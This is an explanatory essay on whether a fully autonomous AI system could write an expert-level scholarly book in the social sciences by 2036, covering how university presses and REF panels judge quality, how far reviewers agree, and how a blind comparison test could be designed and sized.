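# Could AI write an expert-level scholarly book in the social sciences within a decade?

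## What exactly is the question?

Social scientists (economists, sociologists, political scientists, anthropologists and some historians) publish their research mainly as journal articles and books. An article usually reports one finding, while a scholarly book, or monograph, develops a single argument over several hundred pages, documents it with notes and sources, and addresses other specialists. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already write fluent prose on almost any subject. The question is whether one could write a scholarly book, and how soon.

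The full claim is that, by the end of 2036, an AI system given a topic and ordinary research resources could produce a scholarly book in the social sciences that specialists judge to be expert work.

A scholarly book here means a work of about 70,000 to 120,000 words that makes and documents an original argument for specialists. Publishers prefer 70,000 to 110,000 words, roughly ten times the length of a journal article, according to *Monographs in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Okada, 2018). *Researchers' perspectives on the purpose and value of the monograph* (Cambridge University Press and Oxford University Press, 2019), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 researchers, defines a monograph as a specialised work on one argument or theme, written for specialists and not for general readers. The question therefore excludes textbooks and popular books. The historian Stanley Chodorow, quoted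 in a publication of the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), reserves "monograph" for the detailed treatment of a narrow topic and uses "scholarly book" for a work on general or theoretical questions with a wider audience in the field. Both count as scholarly books here.

A book counts as expert work if specialists who don't know who wrote it would judge it as good as a comparable book by an established scholar. Ordinary research resources are roughly what a professor can count on: a university library's subscriptions, public data, statistical software, and a modest budget for things like archival scans or a commercial survey.

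Even with these definitions, the answer depends on four choices: the kind of book, how much a human may contribute, how good the result must be, and whether the test is that AI could write such a book or that one has been published. The choice about human help makes little sense without some idea of what the AI system does, so an explanation of the system comes first.

### Language models, tokens and agents

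A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. It writes by using its prediction to pick the next piece of text, adding that piece to the text so far, and predicting again. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps before answering.

A token is a piece of text. A common word usually takes one token, and a rare word takes several. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn", in which "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four, whereas "trumpet" would have needed only one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token. A monograph full of surnames, place names and foreign titles probably needs somewhat more tokens than the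 rule predicts.

The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, compares it to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of the company's most capable model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the user's material can take up 922,000. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 690,000 words, or between seven and eight monographs. A bibliography of 300 journal articles of 8,000 words each would come to 2.4 million words, or 3.2 million tokens, more than three times what fits. To write a book from that many sources, the system would have to take notes and decide what to keep in the window, much as a human author works from notes.

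An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search, files and a programming environment, so it can carry out many steps by itself. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Willison complains that the word has many meanings and that most people who use it assume everyone shares theirs. He recommends Anthropic's distinction between workflows, in which programmers set the order of the steps in advance, and agents, in which the model directs the process and chooses its tools as it goes. A deep-research system is an agent built to take a question, search, read the sources it finds and write a report with citations. These systems are the closest products on sale today to the system in the claim, though their reports are much shorter than a book.

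### What kind of book

"A book in the social sciences" covers works that have very little in common as tasks. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) Charles Tilly explained a thousand years of European state formation, mostly from what other historians had already published. That is a synthesis, and its raw material is text. A work of theory needs even less material. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) Albert Hirschman proposed that people who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can either leave or complain, and he worked out how the two responses interact. (The book has fewer than 200 pages and probably fails the length requirement. Nobody thinks less of it for that.)

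A quantitative study is based on data. In *Unequal Democracy* (2008), Larry Bartels used income statistics and election surveys to argue that inequality in the United States depends heavily on which party holds power. Anyone can download most of those data, so the difficulty is in choosing the right questions and not drawing false conclusions from the statistics.

Archival history is different because it relies on records that may not have been scanned. Caitlin Rosenthal wrote *Accounting for Slavery* (2018) from the account books of plantations in the American South and the West Indies. A computer can read such records if the archive has scanned them, but otherwise somebody has to visit the archive and often has to know which box to ask for.

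In ethnography, the researcher lives or works among the people under study. Michael Burawoy worked for ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago-area engine plant and, in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), used what he saw there to explain why workers put in as much effort as they did. Access to a library can't replace this kind of fieldwork.

In terms of access to evidence, synthesis and theory are roughly the easiest kinds of book for AI and ethnography is the hardest, because they differ in how much of their material already exists in digital form. This ranking may not hold for originality. A theory book has no new data, so if its idea is stale, it has nothing else to offer. A system might produce a competent quantitative study years before it produced an idea as good as Hirschman's.

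As worded, the claim would be true even if AI could write only one kind of social science book, matching Tilly but not Burawoy. Someone who associates social science with fieldwork would feel misled by that, with some reason, so a useful forecast is explicit about which kind of book it covers.

### How much a human may contribute

At full autonomy, the human supplies only a topic. At the directed level, a human makes choices and comments on the work, much as a supervisor does with a doctoral student, for example by cutting a chapter, suggesting a case to examine or pointing out that an argument does not work. At the assisted level, a human author writes the book and uses AI for tasks such as searching, coding data or polishing prose.

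The question is whether AI could write the book entirely on its own. An excellent book that a person and an AI wrote together would be little evidence of this, because a reader can't tell how much of its quality came from the person.

The line between assigning a topic and doing part of the work is not always clear. "Trade unions and housing policy in postwar Europe" is a topic, but two pages that state a thesis, name the cases and list the main opponents are most of a book proposal, and whoever wrote them has done some of the hardest work. Part of a scholar's job is to find a question worth a book within a broad topic, so a fully autonomous system has to do that too.

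Selecting the best draft is a less obvious form of help. If a person has the system generate fifty manuscripts and submits the best one, that person has contributed an expert judgement that the system may not have been able to make, so the result belongs at the directed level. The system may write fifty and pick one itself, since human authors also discard drafts. A general procedure for writing books that engineers built before anyone knew the topic is part of the system, even if it is a workflow and not an agent in Anthropic's sense, but a procedure that somebody designed for this particular book counts as human direction.

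### How good the book must be

Three thresholds, each higher than the last, help define "expert-level". A publishable book would pass the review of a good university press. A strong book would rank among the better books of its year in its field. A field-leading book would change the field. Respondents to the survey by Cambridge University Press and Oxford University Press described books of this last kind, monographs that define an area of study for years or even decades.

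Field-leading books are rare. Okada reports an estimate that American university presses published about 4,000 monographs a year between 2009 and 2013, some 3,000 of them in the humanities. Only a handful in any year can reorganise a discipline. Most professors never write such a book, so AI shouldn't have to write one to count as expert-level. The claim compares AI's book with an established scholar's, which ordinarily means one that a good press accepted and specialists found worth having. A publishable book is therefore enough to meet the claim. The forecast for strong or field-leading books should be lower, perhaps much lower.

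### Could write, or has been published

Someone could read the claim as a prediction that a university press will publish a book by an AI before 2037. Anyone could check that prediction, but it differs from the claim that AI will be able to write an expert-level book. AI might be able to write one that no press publishes, or a press might publish an AI's book that falls short of expert level.

A press may turn down a good manuscript. Okada cites estimates that a monograph now sells as few as 200 to 400 copies, and relays anecdotal evidence that many presses reject manuscripts they might otherwise consider worth publishing. An AI author would also face any rules the press had about authorship, and a manuscript finished in the autumn of 2036 would hardly be in print by December. Conversely, a publisher might bring out a mediocre AI book for its novelty, and publication would then overstate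 what the system could do.

The claim is therefore about what a system could write. Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, includes a similarly worded question about when an AI will first write a paper that a good humanities journal could publish, and suggests that credible experts could settle it by judging whether the paper was good enough. Someone has to run a fair test to settle a claim worded this way, since no event will settle it otherwise.

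The question has ninety versions, because it can combine any of five kinds of book, three levels of autonomy, three quality thresholds and two readings of the verb. The easiest version is a publishable synthesis by a human author with AI help, which hardly anyone would doubt is possible. The hardest is a published, field-leading ethnography by a system that received only a topic. People who argue about whether "AI will write scholarly books" often have different versions in mind. The main version here is whether a fully autonomous AI "could write" a book of at least publishable quality, of whichever kind turns out to be most feasible.

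### The size of the task

How much text is a monograph? Take 90,000 words, near the middle of the range. At 1.25 tokens a word that is 112,500 tokens. Sempere offers a conversion into human working time: eight hours of typing at 100 words a minute, with 1.25 tokens to the word, makes 60,000 tokens a day. On that measure the whole book is 1.9 days of typing. A hundred words a minute is fast, and at a more ordinary 40 the job takes nearly five days, but the point survives. (OpenAI's rule of thumb would put the book at 120,000 tokens. The typing time does not change, since a typist works in words.)

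The amount is also small for a current model. OpenAI's specification for GPT-6 Astra gives a limit of 128,000 tokens per response and a price of $50 per million output tokens. A 90,000-word manuscript would just fit into one response and cost about $6. This would be a poor way to write a book, because it would leave the model between 8,000 and 15,500 tokens for the hidden reasoning it does before answering, which also counts as output, according to OpenAI.

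Scholars take much longer to write a book than to type it. One respondent to the presses' survey, quoted in Times Higher Education, called monographs "three-year voyages". Three years contain about 660 working days. Even if teaching and meetings leave the author only a third of them for the book, typing accounts for less than one per cent of the work.

Producing text, then, is not the hard part. But Cambridge University Press and Oxford University Press found that for most authors in the humanities and social sciences, writing the monograph is part of the research, because they discover what they think and how the pieces connect as they draft. So one cannot subtract the two days of typing and treat the rest as finished research that an author could hand over to be written up. A system that produces sentences easily still has to do the thinking that a human does while drafting them.

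That leaves four hard parts: accuracy, evidence, argument and coherence. Every note must cite a real work and represent it accurately. The author must find or gather relevant evidence, including material that is not yet online. The central argument must be new to people who have spent their careers on the subject, and must withstand their objections. Later chapters must use the terms, facts and conclusions of earlier ones consistently, and must add something to them.

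## What makes a social-science book expert work, and who decides?

Scholars seldom know what a book will argue when they begin it. They start with an interest, and they tend to find the question worth 90,000 words while looking for something else. *Books Take Time*, by Van Dien, collects accounts from University of Utah Press authors. One of them, Melissa Darby, set out to compare Native groups on the Oregon coast with the people whom Sir Francis Drake met when he landed in North America. While reading, she found that the archaeologist Zelia Nuttall had placed the landing further north than San Francisco, and that historians had sidelined Nuttall. Darby followed this up, grew suspicious of a brass plate that supposedly dated from Drake's visit, and ended up writing a book about a hoax, a subject nobody could have given her at the start.

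A scholar reads throughout the project to find out what others have claimed and which claims still matter, since specialists will want to see the strongest opponents answered. Gathering evidence can take years. For *The Crimson Cowboys*, Jerry Spangler made repeated trips to the Peabody Museum at Harvard and several into the backcountry to retrace old routes, and he spent over five years on basic research before he wrote anything. To turn evidence into findings, the scholar codes interviews, compares cases or fits statistical models, and tries to rule out the explanations a critic would prefer. The scholar then draws the findings together into one claim that the whole book defends.

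Authors differ in when they start drafting. Donald Grayson does all the research first, thinks for months, and starts writing only when he has the chapter outlines in his head. Val Holley researches and writes at the same time, but could not have assembled whole chapters without three or four years of research. Corinne Heyning Laverty had a basic outline after about a year and then added material in layers, which took about six years in all.

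Colleagues and conference audiences usually see parts of the draft before a press does. The author may have to return to the archive or the data to answer their objections, and later those of the press's reviewers. A late discovery can invalidate an early chapter. A system that went through these stages once, in order, would have an easier task than most scholars and would probably write a worse book.

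### Years and hours

The amount of work a book takes matters for a forecast because AI systems are often measured by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. Good figures for books are hard to find. Twenty of Van Dien's authors estimated the time from deciding to write the book to finishing a first draft. Their answers ranged from one year to twenty and averaged 5.8, and six authors said five. When she asked how many hours they had spent writing, three authors said 2,000 to 3,000. Most of the others said the hours were impossible to quantify or just answered "thousands!"

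This is thin evidence. The press has a regional list that includes natural history and art as well as social science, the authors answered from memory, and the survey missed people who gave up on their books. The hours may also leave out much of the research, since the question was about writing.

Another way to estimate the hours is to multiply the years a book takes by the share of working time spent on it. A working year of 220 eight-hour days has 1,760 hours. An author who spends a third of their working time on a book for three years, the length of the "three-year voyages" described by a respondent quoted in Times Higher Education, puts in about 1,800 hours. Over 5.8 years, a third of working time comes to 3,400 hours and half to 5,100. As a check, a doctoral student who works full time on a thesis for three years puts in about 5,300 hours, including some spent learning how to do research.

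So 2,000 to 6,000 hours is a defensible range for research and writing together, with 3,500 as a middle guess. The shares of a third and a half are assumptions, and the middle figure is accurate to within a factor of two at best. Fieldwork pushes a book towards the top of the range or past it. Burawoy's ten months on the shop floor alone would come to nearly 1,500 hours.

Some schedules look much shorter. The Center for Engaged Learning's *Timelines for Publishing an Academic Book* allows 16 weeks for proposals and a contract, then five months to finish the manuscript. Authors can presumably keep to that only if they have done most of the research beforehand. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels grade the research of British universities, allows for more time. Under REF 2029's *Contributions to Knowledge and Understanding* (2025), a university can claim most kinds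 of work by a former employee if the research took place there within two years before publication. The limit is five years for long works and for projects that needed years of sustained activity.

Publication adds a further wait, though that wait involves little extra work. In *How publishing a monograph can take much longer than anticipated*, Leach (2010) says her book on the composer Guillaume de Machaut was "nearly out" for many years.

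### How a university press decides

An acquisitions editor at the press makes the first decision. These editors look for promising books in a field and help authors develop them. The Association of University Presses' *Best Practices for Peer Review of Scholarly Books* (2022) describes the usual procedure. An editor may send a proposal out for review and even offer a contract based on it, but publication normally still depends on reviews of the complete manuscript and approval by a board of academics. The University of Chicago Press, for example, often gets reports on a proposal and sample chapters, then has the finished manuscript reviewed too.

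Two specialists generally read the full manuscript at the same time. They get at least six to eight weeks and a modest payment in cash or books. The author responds formally to their reports, explaining what will change and defending what won't, and the editor then takes the project to the board. Pennsylvania State University Press follows much the same order. Its own editor assesses the manuscript first, followed by two or more outside scholars and then a faculty committee.

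Reviewers of book manuscripts usually know who wrote them, which is less common with journal articles. The Association of University Presses explains that it is hard to hide an author's identity throughout a book, and that reviewers also consider how the manuscript fits with the author's earlier work. This makes press review a problematic measure of expert level, which here means the judgement of specialists who do not know who wrote the book. Reviewers may be more patient with a thin chapter if the author is famous. An AI system would have no such reputation, and reviewers who knew that it had written the manuscript might be harsher than usual, or more lenient out of curiosity.

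There are exceptions. The University of Delaware Press (2024) gives its reviewers a form with a box they can tick to learn the author's identity, if the author agrees. This suggests that the press sends out at least some manuscripts without the author's name.

The same form is a good guide to what reviewers look for. Delaware asks them whether the manuscript makes a significant contribution, engages with the most recent scholarship, and omits any important sources. It also asks who the audience is and whether the book is well organised, clear and readable. Reviewers then choose one of four verdicts: against publication, in favour if the author makes the required revisions, in favour with revisions at the author's discretion, or strongly in favour.

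Other presses ask reviewers similar questions. In its *Guidelines for Peer Review Reports* (2023), the University Press of Colorado poses nine, starting by asking reviewers to state the manuscript's main arguments and conclusions. This is a good test because a reviewer who can't do it has found a serious fault. In its *Peer Review Guidelines*, Helsinki University Press asks, among other things, whether the text is competent scholarship, whether it offers new information or data, and whether the author knows the essential literature. All three presses also ask whether the author has taken account of a diverse range of voices or scholars.

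Neither American press asks reviewers to check the notes against the sources. Delaware asks them to report suspected plagiarism, factual errors, and quotations or paraphrases that lack proper documentation, but they can do this using only the manuscript and their own expertise. The University Press of Colorado expects a report of two to four pages. This works tolerably well because reviewers can usually assume that a professor has read the works in her bibliography. They could not assume this of an AI system, so a favourable report would be weaker evidence that its book was accurate.

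A rejection doesn't prove that a book falls short either. Colorado warns reviewers that it receives plenty of worthy submissions and has to be very selective, and it asks them whether the book suits the press. Editors also have a good deal of freedom to support a book. If two reports conflict, an editor may find a third reader, ask for a revision and another review, or sometimes go to the board with one favourable report and a persuasive response from the author. The Association of University Presses wants editors to be able to champion a worthy project even after a negative review, because pathbreaking work is often controversial. Publication therefore shows both that a book passed a test of quality and that someone at the press wanted it.

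### How British assessors grade research, and what a thesis requires

A press accepts or rejects a book, while the REF grades it, and money depends on the grades. According to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), the results help to distribute around £2 billion a year. Expert panels in 34 subject areas do the grading, and research outputs such as books and articles count for 55 per cent of the result. A university can ask for a long work to count as two outputs, but the panels have ruled out three or four, so a monograph can count for no more than two articles.

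Panels grade each output on originality, significance and rigour. Edinburgh Napier University's *Output Assessment Criteria* (2019) define the terms:

- Originality is how far a work offers a fresh approach to its subject, or marks a clear departure from earlier research.
- Significance is the influence that it has had, or is likely to have, on a field or on practice.
- Rigour requires a clear purpose, a suitable method and compelling evidence that the author has achieved the purpose.

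REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* defines four-star work as "world-leading" in all three respects, and three-star work as internationally excellent but short of the highest standard. Aberystwyth University's *REF Research Output Quality Criteria* defines two-star work as recognised internationally and one-star work as recognised nationally. It places agenda-setting work at four stars, an important contribution to new thinking at three, and incremental advances lower.

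The social-science panels have been more specific about the top grade, four stars. Under REF's *Main Panel C supplementary criteria*, they expect a four-star work to have some of a list of characteristics, such as outstanding novelty, exceptionally rigorous research design, an exceptionally significant data set, or a formative influence on the intellectual agenda. Because a work needs only some of these, a book could earn four stars for its data and methods without changing its field, so a four-star book is not necessarily "field-leading".

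A doctoral thesis is a useful lower standard for comparison because it is often about as long as a monograph. It must make an original contribution to knowledge and satisfy examiners that the candidate can do independent research. Because the examiners are certifying a person as well as a text, a thesis can pass with a dutiful survey of the literature and a narrow claim that few people outside the examination will ever need. Authors who turn a thesis into a book usually cut the survey, widen the claim and rewrite for readers who are not obliged to finish it. An AI system that could produce a passable thesis would have made substantial progress, but it would not yet have met the standard of an expert-level book.

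### Criteria for the three thresholds

Most of the reviewers' questions and the REF's standards fit under six headings. The table sets out what a publishable, a strong and a field-leading book would need under each one.

| Criterion | Publishable | Strong | Field-leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Makes a claim that specialists had not already made or refuted | Changes how specialists understand the topic | Supplies a concept or question on which others build |
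| Significance | Matters to people who work on the topic | Matters to the wider field | Shapes the field's agenda for years |
| Evidence and method | Support the claim and deal with the main objections | Persuade specialists who began as sceptics | Become a model or resource for later work |
| Command of the literature | No important work is missing | Gives readers a better account of the debate than they had | Makes older accounts of the debate look dated |
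| Accuracy | Sources exist and support what the author says; errors are few and minor | The same | The same |
| Coherence | Chapters are consistent and serve one argument | Each chapter strengthens the argument | Readers can restate the argument and apply it elsewhere |

The standard for accuracy is the same at every threshold because it is a minimum requirement. A book with invented sources fails however brilliant its argument, though perfect notes are not enough if the book has nothing to say. The thresholds differ mainly in originality and significance. They correspond roughly to the British grades: a publishable book would earn two or three stars, a strong one three or four, and field-leading books would be a small group among those with four. The table excludes questions about course sales and a press's list because they concern the market. Missing voices count under literature or evidence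 when their absence weakens the argument.

The field-leading column is hard to apply to a new book. In December 2036, specialists would have to predict whether a book finished that autumn would shape its field for years, just as REF panels judge the likely influence of recent work.

### How far expert reviewers agree

All of this depends on whether experts can recognise quality, and they agree about it less than one might hope. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies in which two or more people reviewed the same manuscripts, 19,443 in total. They measured agreement in two ways.

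The intraclass correlation is, roughly, the share of the variation in reviewers' ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than disagreement between reviewers. It would be 1 if reviewers always agreed. The average was 0.34 when the true level of agreement was allowed to differ from study to study, and 0.23 when it was assumed to be the same in all of them. Larger studies found less agreement, so the true value may be closer to 0.23.

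Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If reviewers agree on a share *p* of manuscripts and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The average was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend half of all manuscripts, they would agree on 50 per cent of them by chance, and on 58.5 per cent with a kappa of 0.17.

Bornmann and colleagues tested seven possible explanations for why reviewers agreed more in some studies than in others. Two were statistically significant, and one of them was whether a study described its rating system. Discipline and whether reviewers knew the author's name were not significant. Hiding the author's name may make a judgement fairer, but these results give little reason to expect it to make reviewers agree more.

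The figures are for journals and conferences. Agreement on books could be lower, because a monograph gives reviewers more to disagree about, or higher, because two reviewers may agree partly because they both know and admire the author. Some of the disagreement is about what standard to apply. The Association of University Presses notes that two reviewers quite often give similar feedback but make different recommendations.

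Quality can be real even when specialists' agreement about it is low. Their ratings correlate less when the manuscripts are similar in quality, and people who submit to serious journals have mostly screened out their worst work already. Specialists would surely agree more if half the submissions were nonsense. They have trouble with finer distinctions, such as whether a competent book is also a strong one, and several of the thresholds here depend on those distinctions.

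Averaging the ratings of more reviewers makes the result more reliable. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer and reviewers err independently, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), by the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r* is 0.34, the average of the two reviewers a press normally uses has a reliability of 0.51. Reaching 0.8, a common benchmark for dependable measurement, takes eight reviewers. If *r* is 0.23, it takes fourteen, which is more specialists than any press could afford to have read every manuscript.

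One acceptance is therefore weak evidence, especially if the author can keep trying. If any given specialist had only a 30 per cent chance of recommending a doubtful manuscript, two independent reviewers would both recommend it 9 per cent of the time. If the author sent it to ten presses in turn, each with two fresh reviewers, the chance that at least one press received two favourable reports would be 61 per cent. Readers could infer little from news of the first AI-written book to pass peer review unless they knew how many presses had turned it down. A single rejection would also be weak evidence, since presses reject good books by established scholars too.

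"At expert level" thus describes how specialists would tend to judge a book, and it makes sense only in comparison with how they judge books by humans. If established scholars' manuscripts regularly divide reviewers, an AI's manuscript may divide them too and still meet the standard. It would fall short if reviewers reliably rated it lower, or if they kept finding a kind of fault in it that they seldom find in their colleagues' work.

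## What test would show that an AI system had met the standard?

Submitting the manuscript to a university press is the obvious test, but an imperfect one. Presses already ask specialists which scholarly books deserve publication, and an acceptance would convince many people who distrust AI benchmarks. But two reviewers are a small sample, and presses turn down good books by humans for lack of room. A press's rules or the law can also block an AI-written book before anyone judges its quality.

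### Acceptance by a university press

Penn State University Press' *Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* allows AI to support scholarly work but not to replace human authorship, judgement or responsibility. Authors who use AI to draft or reorganise text, or to analyse data the book relies on, must name the tool, explain its role and describe how a human oversaw the output. Spell-checking and light copyediting need no disclosure. Compliance is a condition of submission.

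The press could therefore publish an assisted book and perhaps a directed one. It would have to refuse a book by a fully autonomous system, even if both reviewers thought it was the best manuscript of the year. Better systems may not change that, because the policy's main ground is that the humanities and social sciences depend on human interpretation and moral reasoning. The policy also mentions faults that developers might fix, such as inaccuracy and bias. Other presses may be stricter or more relaxed.

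Copyright is a further obstacle. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his own system as the sole author of an image. A person who arranges or rewrites an AI's text may own what they added, but a press that published a book written entirely by AI in the United States would have trouble stopping others from reprinting it. In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, though the government has consulted on abolishing this rule. In either country, a person would have to sign the contract and promise that the book libels nobody, because an AI system can't.

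A refusal on any of these grounds is no evidence about the book's quality. An acceptance would be hard to interpret too. If a press with rules like Penn State's accepted the book, the named human author would have either done a good part of the work or concealed how little they did. A press could instead lend its reviewers to a cleaner test. The reviewers would agree in advance that some manuscripts might be by AI, and the press would not promise to publish any of them.

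### Reception by the field

Reviews, citations and prizes reflect the opinions of far more than two readers and are the only direct evidence that a book has changed its field, but they arrive late. Thelwall and Cox (2025), in *Estimating the quality of academic books from their descriptions with ChatGPT*, studied books from 2019 and allowed nearly five years for citations to build up. On that schedule, citations of a book finished in autumn 2036 would be worth counting in about 2041.

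The counts would be unreliable even then. As Thelwall and Cox explain, the main citation databases, Scopus and the Web of Science, index books from only selected academic publishers. Many citations to books come from other books, so the databases miss them. Google Books searches find 50 per cent more citations than Scopus, but fewer than Google Scholar. Thelwall and Cox know of no earlier study of whether citation counts track the quality of books.

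Citation counts could also overstate the scholarly merit of an AI-written book, because hundreds of authors might cite it as a curiosity in articles about AI without reading most of it. Prizes could overlook a good book, since committees mostly consider what publishers submit, and a book that no press would publish would be unlikely to win.

### The verdict of a panel

Forecasters often face questions that no public event will settle, and one solution is to let experts decide. The 2023 list of AI questions that included one about a publishable humanities paper relies heavily on a "resolution council", a group of people whose best estimate counts as the answer.

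Monographs make little money, so nobody may have seriously tried to have an AI write one by 2036. Unlike presses and prize committees, a panel could still examine what the systems of the day do and judge whether one of them would have succeeded. The panel could also settle disputes about the rules, such as whether a two-page brief counts as a topic or as human direction.

A panel's verdict depends on who sits on it, so forecasting the verdict partly means forecasting the members' opinions. AI researchers might admire a competent survey that a sociologist would find stale. Sociologists might expect more of a machine than they do of their colleagues. One confident member can also sway the others in a meeting. The Delphi procedure reduces that last risk by having members answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. It doesn't help if the panel has read only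 excerpts. Any bet or market on the question needs a panel or some other agreed rule to settle it. Panel members should write down their criteria before they see a manuscript.

### Blind comparison with a human book

Under the definition of expert level, the most direct test is to give a specialist two unsigned manuscripts, one by the AI and one by an established scholar, and ask which is better.

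*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, applied this kind of test to shorter work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, on their own jobs. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

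The scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, gives 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 for GPT-5.4 and 80.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These are the company's own figures, and heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* warns that its benchmark tables are of limited use for comparing companies because several have no results for competing models. (The GDPval results do include competitors.)

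A newer model doesn't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, rates GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its adaptation of GDPval. Under the usual Elo formula, Astra's work would win about 44 per cent of comparisons with Sol's. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work. Anyone testing a book-writing system should set in advance how much work the system can do.

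"Wins or ties" is also a generous measure. If two equally good authors tied in 20 per cent of comparisons, each would win 40 per cent and score 60 per cent. For books, it would be better to make the specialist choose a winner, or to count a tie as half a win.

The 84.9 per cent figure is a poor forecast for monographs, partly because the 220 tasks took a human expert only 404 minutes on average. The middle guess for a monograph is 3,500 hours, about 500 times as long. Patwardhan and colleagues found in 2025 that models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. Newer models may do better on long tasks, but nobody has measured this trend for tasks anywhere near as long as writing a book.

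The tasks also came with full instructions, whereas a fully autonomous author would start with only a topic. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context for itself.

A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29 per cent of its answers bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3 per cent catastrophic. Scholars would not want to co-author a book with a system that occasionally invented interviews, but such a system could still have a very good win rate if its books were usually excellent.

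Removing the author's name is not enough to keep the comparison blind. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that graders may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes, Claude's tended to be in the first person, and Grok's sometimes referred to Grok by name. The researchers did not remove these signs because editing the text would have changed the work being tested. A 90,000-word book has far more room for such habits. After each specialist chooses, testers should at least ask them to guess which author was the AI, and publish how often the guesses were right.

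The human book used for comparison must be chosen just as carefully. If it is already published, specialists may have read it or heard the author present it, and the AI may have seen it in training. It will also have benefited from reviewers' reports and an editor. Using a manuscript that a press has accepted but not yet published, with the author's permission, reduces these problems, provided that the AI also gets a round of reports and a chance to revise. In a small field, some readers will still recognise the author from the archives used.

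### How many readings it takes

Suppose the AI's books really are as good as the human ones, so that specialists prefer them 50 per cent of the time. No finite test can prove exact equality, so the testers choose a margin, say 40 per cent, and try to show that the true rate is above it. They accept a 5 per cent risk of passing a system whose true rate is only 40 per cent, and they want an 80 per cent chance of passing one whose true rate is 50. The number of independent comparisons they need is about

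*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 155

The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single choice when the true rate is 50 per cent, and 0.1 is the difference between 50 and 40 per cent. The system passes if specialists prefer its book in at least 73 of the 155 comparisons.

At 250 words a minute, two books of 90,000 words each take 12 hours to read. Reading for the whole test would take 1,860 expert hours, a little more than one person's working year, not counting time for notes or reports. At $100 an hour, that would cost $186,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but most sociology departments could not.

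Even this test is fairly imprecise. A system with a true rate of 45 per cent would pass only about a third of the time, so one failure wouldn't show that a system was far from the standard.

The 155 comparisons also have to be independent, which strictly means 155 specialists, each reading a different pair of books. Testers could produce the AI's books fairly easily, but they would struggle to find 155 unpublished manuscripts by established scholars, so they will want several specialists to read each pair, or each specialist to read several pairs. Either approach raises the number of comparisons required, because the judgments are no longer independent. If five specialists read the same pair and the human book happens to be weak, all five may prefer the AI's, and their votes provide less information than votes on five separate pairs would. Similarly, a specialist who dislikes formal models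 will bring that dislike to every pair they read.

The standard correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of readers per pair and *ρ* is the correlation between their choices. With five readers and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. The table shows how this and other changes affect the cost.

| Version of the test | Comparisons | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
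| 40% margin, every comparison independent | 155 | 1,860 |
| 40% margin, 56 pairs with five readers each | 280 | 3,360 |
| 45% margin, every comparison independent | 619 | 7,428 |
| 30% margin, every comparison independent | 39 | 468 |

Reusing judges as well as books would add to the second row. At the extreme, 155 specialists could all compare the same AI book with the same human one. That would measure one pair precisely but provide very weak evidence that the system could repeat the result.

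The cheap version in the last row is close to worthless, because specialists disagree so much that every preference rate is pushed towards 50 per cent. Suppose one book in each pair really is better, and two specialists choose the same one 58.5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of reviewers with a kappa of 0.17. If they are equally perceptive, each picks the better book about 71 per cent of the time. An AI whose book was worse in every pair would still win 29 per cent of comparisons, just short of a 30 per cent margin. If its book was worse in two thirds of the pairs, it would win 43 per cent and pass a large enough test with a 40 per cent margin.

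Testers can check whether specialists are able to judge quality by including some pairs with a known answer, such as a sound manuscript and a copy whose central argument someone has deliberately damaged. If specialists can't tell those apart, their indifference between the AI's book and the scholar's is little evidence that the two are equally good. Having them read only an introduction and one chapter would save most of the hours, but they then couldn't judge whether the book is coherent as a whole.

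### Keeping the test honest

The developer should log everything that a human tells the system between assigning the topic and receiving the finished manuscript. Instructions that apply to any task count as part of the system, unlike a prompt that named the best archive for this particular book. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a long general prompt about checking its files for errors and formatting.

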